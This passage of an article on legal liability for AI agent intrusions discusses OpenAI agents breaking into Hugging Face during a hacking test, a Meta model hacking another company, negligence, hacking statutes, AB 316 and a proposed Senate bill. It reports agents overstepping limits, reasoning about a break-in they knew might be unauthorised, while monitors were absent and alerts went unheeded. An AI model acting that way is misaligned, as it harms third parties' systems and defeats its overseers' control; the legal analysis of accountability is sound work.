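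The missed warning in May may have mattered even more. The research model's agents had trained while the message board and unintended internet access existed. If the team that noticed them had been able to get the training stopped, the model might not have learned to look for them. This is speculative, because nobody has retrained the model under other conditions.

The on-call staff received an alert and let the test continue. Whether they are to blame depends on what their job required. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when to report a concern and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the earlier rules left this unclear, part of the fault lies with the managers who wrote them, as it did with those who designed Rafaela Vasquez's job at Uber. OpenAI acknowledges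 that some of the early signals should have led to a faster response.

### Meta's contractor and an Australian website

Other companies disclosed similar incidents. Cyprus Mail reports that Anthropic's models breached three companies' systems from April onwards, and that one of Meta's models hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Meta said that Irregular, a firm that runs such tests for it, had misconfigured the test and accidentally given the model internet access. Irregular did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

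Meta's statement is, for now, only its own account of the contractor's fault. If it is accurate, the contractor is another party involved in deploying the model. The contractor's mistake would explain how the model could reach another company, but not why it attacked one. Meta trained the model and chose the contractor, so it would still have to explain what it did to keep the model within its task and whether it checked the contractor's work. The victim might be able to sue both, and they could then bring claims against each other.

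OpenAI's agents were also linked to an intrusion into an Australian government website that contained health information, according to The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. The intrusion is separate from the notice given to the government, because an agent may break in without anyone at the company knowing. Once the company finds out, people there decide whom to tell and when.

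If OpenAI told the Australian government late, the people who knew about the intrusion and had the job of reporting it are responsible for the delay. The agents' unpredictability would not excuse them, because the agents had no part in deciding when to report. The harm would also be different, since officials who don't know about an intrusion can't warn patients or change passwords. Judging a delay would require knowing when OpenAI discovered the intrusion and when it should have. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but it can be criticized for not detecting the attack earlier.

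### Negligence and foreseeability

Hugging Face seems to have the most direct claim against OpenAI, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, says he has no plans to sue. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he instead asked OpenAI to publish the details and provide $100 million in computing resources for cyber defence. These requests resemble the explanation and repair that Goetze thinks engineers owe to people their systems harm.

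If a victim sued, the most likely claim would be negligence. The parties would probably argue mainly about what OpenAI could have foreseen and how much security was enough.

OpenAI could argue that the agents used security flaws nobody had known about. That is a reasonable defence if the question is whether it could have predicted this particular attack. But courts may ask whether it could have foreseen the general type of harm, and each warning strengthened the case that it could. By 5 July, OpenAI knew that agents taking this test had taken over one of its own services, so it could fairly easily have foreseen that they might attack someone else's.

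The claimant would also have to show that reasonable precautions were missing. The absence of the monitors is good evidence, because OpenAI already used them on much of its other work and can't easily claim that they were unknown or impractical. Causation is harder to prove. OpenAI's own estimate of when the monitors would have raised an alarm could help, but the claimant would still have to show that someone would have acted on the alarm, and the on-call staff had not stopped the test in June.

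Once several companies have reported break-ins by AI agents, another developer will find it difficult to argue in court that it could not have foreseen one. These reports help other companies prevent break-ins, but they also make those companies easier to sue if they fail to.

### Hacking laws and the problem of intent

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. It also lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000, as Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains. Several law firms cited by Cyprus Mail say no court has decided how to determine intent when an AI program, rather than a person, causes an intrusion.

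A claimant could try to show that either the agents or an OpenAI employee intended the break-in. Some of the agents' reasoning includes a plan to get into Hugging Face and an acknowledgement that this might be unauthorised, which would look like evidence of intent if a person had written it. But a court would need a reason to attribute the agents' apparent intention to OpenAI. Nothing published suggests that any employee intended the break-in. The staff intended to test the agents' hacking skills on programs set up for the purpose.

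On 5 August 2026, an appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that the AI company Perplexity's agents had broken this law by covertly accessing private customer accounts. The ruling is of limited help to OpenAI because Perplexity's agents were acting on behalf of human users, whereas nobody at Hugging Face had let OpenAI's agents in. It is also not a final judgment on Amazon's claim.

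### What California's AB 316 rules out

Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI, but a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) did, in a California court in September 2026. The lawsuit relies on the state's hacking law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else's system to be accessed. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

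LASST also cites AB 316, a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the law bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

AB 316 bars the defense that the AI acted on its own, but the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case. OpenAI could argue that it lacked the knowledge the hacking law requires, because none of its staff knew about the break-in until it was over. LASST could answer that staff knew about earlier misconduct and let the testing continue. AB 316 does not seem to settle whether knowing about a risk counts as knowingly causing the access.

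Under AB 316, a company can still argue that its conduct did not cause the injury, or that others share the responsibility. Meta could therefore point to its contractor's mistake, although it could not simply blame its model.

Causation may be especially hard for LASST to prove because the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST. ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that LASST claims it was harmed by diverting resources to educate regulators and the public about the incident. OpenAI could reply that LASST chose to do this work. If a court accepts that reply, the case could end without a ruling on whether OpenAI is liable for what its agents did.

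LASST wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and require changes to how the company develops AI. It also alleges that OpenAI supervised the agents poorly after disabling their safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. Because that allegation concerns human conduct, LASST could make it even without AB 316.

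Florida's attorney general is using consumer protection law against OpenAI. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that the state sued on 1 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, claiming that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as safe when it was not. The state also sued Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally. It later cited the break-ins when it asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. The break-ins may support the claim that OpenAI's products are unsafe, but the Hugging Face attack came mostly from a model that customers could not use.

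### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill on 1 October 2026 that would address the problem of intent more directly. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes separate tests for operators, who run an agent, and developers, who build it:

- An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
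- A developer would be liable, under civil and criminal law, for failing to provide reasonable safeguards against hacking if it knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack.

The test for developers would fit the Hugging Face case well. OpenAI was measuring the agents' ability to hack, so it had reason to know they might have it. The argument would then be about safeguards, and nobody would have to prove that an employee meant to attack Hugging Face. Without the words "had reason to know", a developer could protect itself by not testing its models, which would reward the wilful ignorance that made the profit dial attractive.

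The test for operators is less clear, at least in MeriTalk's summary. Recklessness normally means knowingly taking a risk. If the agent has to be reckless, a court would need to decide whether software can have that state of mind. The test makes more sense if the operator has to be reckless. A business that gave an agent excessive access after a warning could then be liable, while one that used it normally would not be. Hawley has said he wants to hold users liable when they deploy agents recklessly, which supports the second reading.

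Much would also depend on what counts as a reasonable safeguard. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate hearing that agents work so fast and do so much that people often can't supervise them in detail (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, 2026). Companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Requiring a person to watch every agent would be as unrealistic as asking a driver to react to an alarm in 0.2 seconds. But a law could reasonably require a company to run the monitoring software it already has and to give someone the authority to stop a test.

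The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, so the bill's prospects are uncertain. Dickinson Wright still described the bill as a proposal on 9 November.

### Contracts that make the customer "solely responsible"

The senators want developers to bear more liability, but some contracts shift it to customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A customer might accept this without much thought, since few businesses can negotiate with such a provider.

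A contract like this doesn't normally bind a victim who never signed it. If a customer's agent broke into another company's system, that company could still try to sue the developer. The developer might then use the contract's terms to make the customer pay, or to defend itself if the customer asked for help with the bill. That could make the customer a liability sink, like the doctors discussed earlier.

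OpenAI and Hugging Face had no such contract, because OpenAI was running its own agents. Responsibility is harder to divide when one company trains a model, another builds an agent from it and a third gives the agent access to its accounts. An employee may also start using the agent without telling the IT department. Each of these parties makes decisions that the others can't fully see.

Holding the customer "solely responsible" does not account for these differences. It is fair to charge customers for the damage if they gave an agent far more access than it needed or ignored the provider's warnings. But if the agent broke into another system because of something it learned in training, the customer would be paying for a decision that only the developer could have changed.
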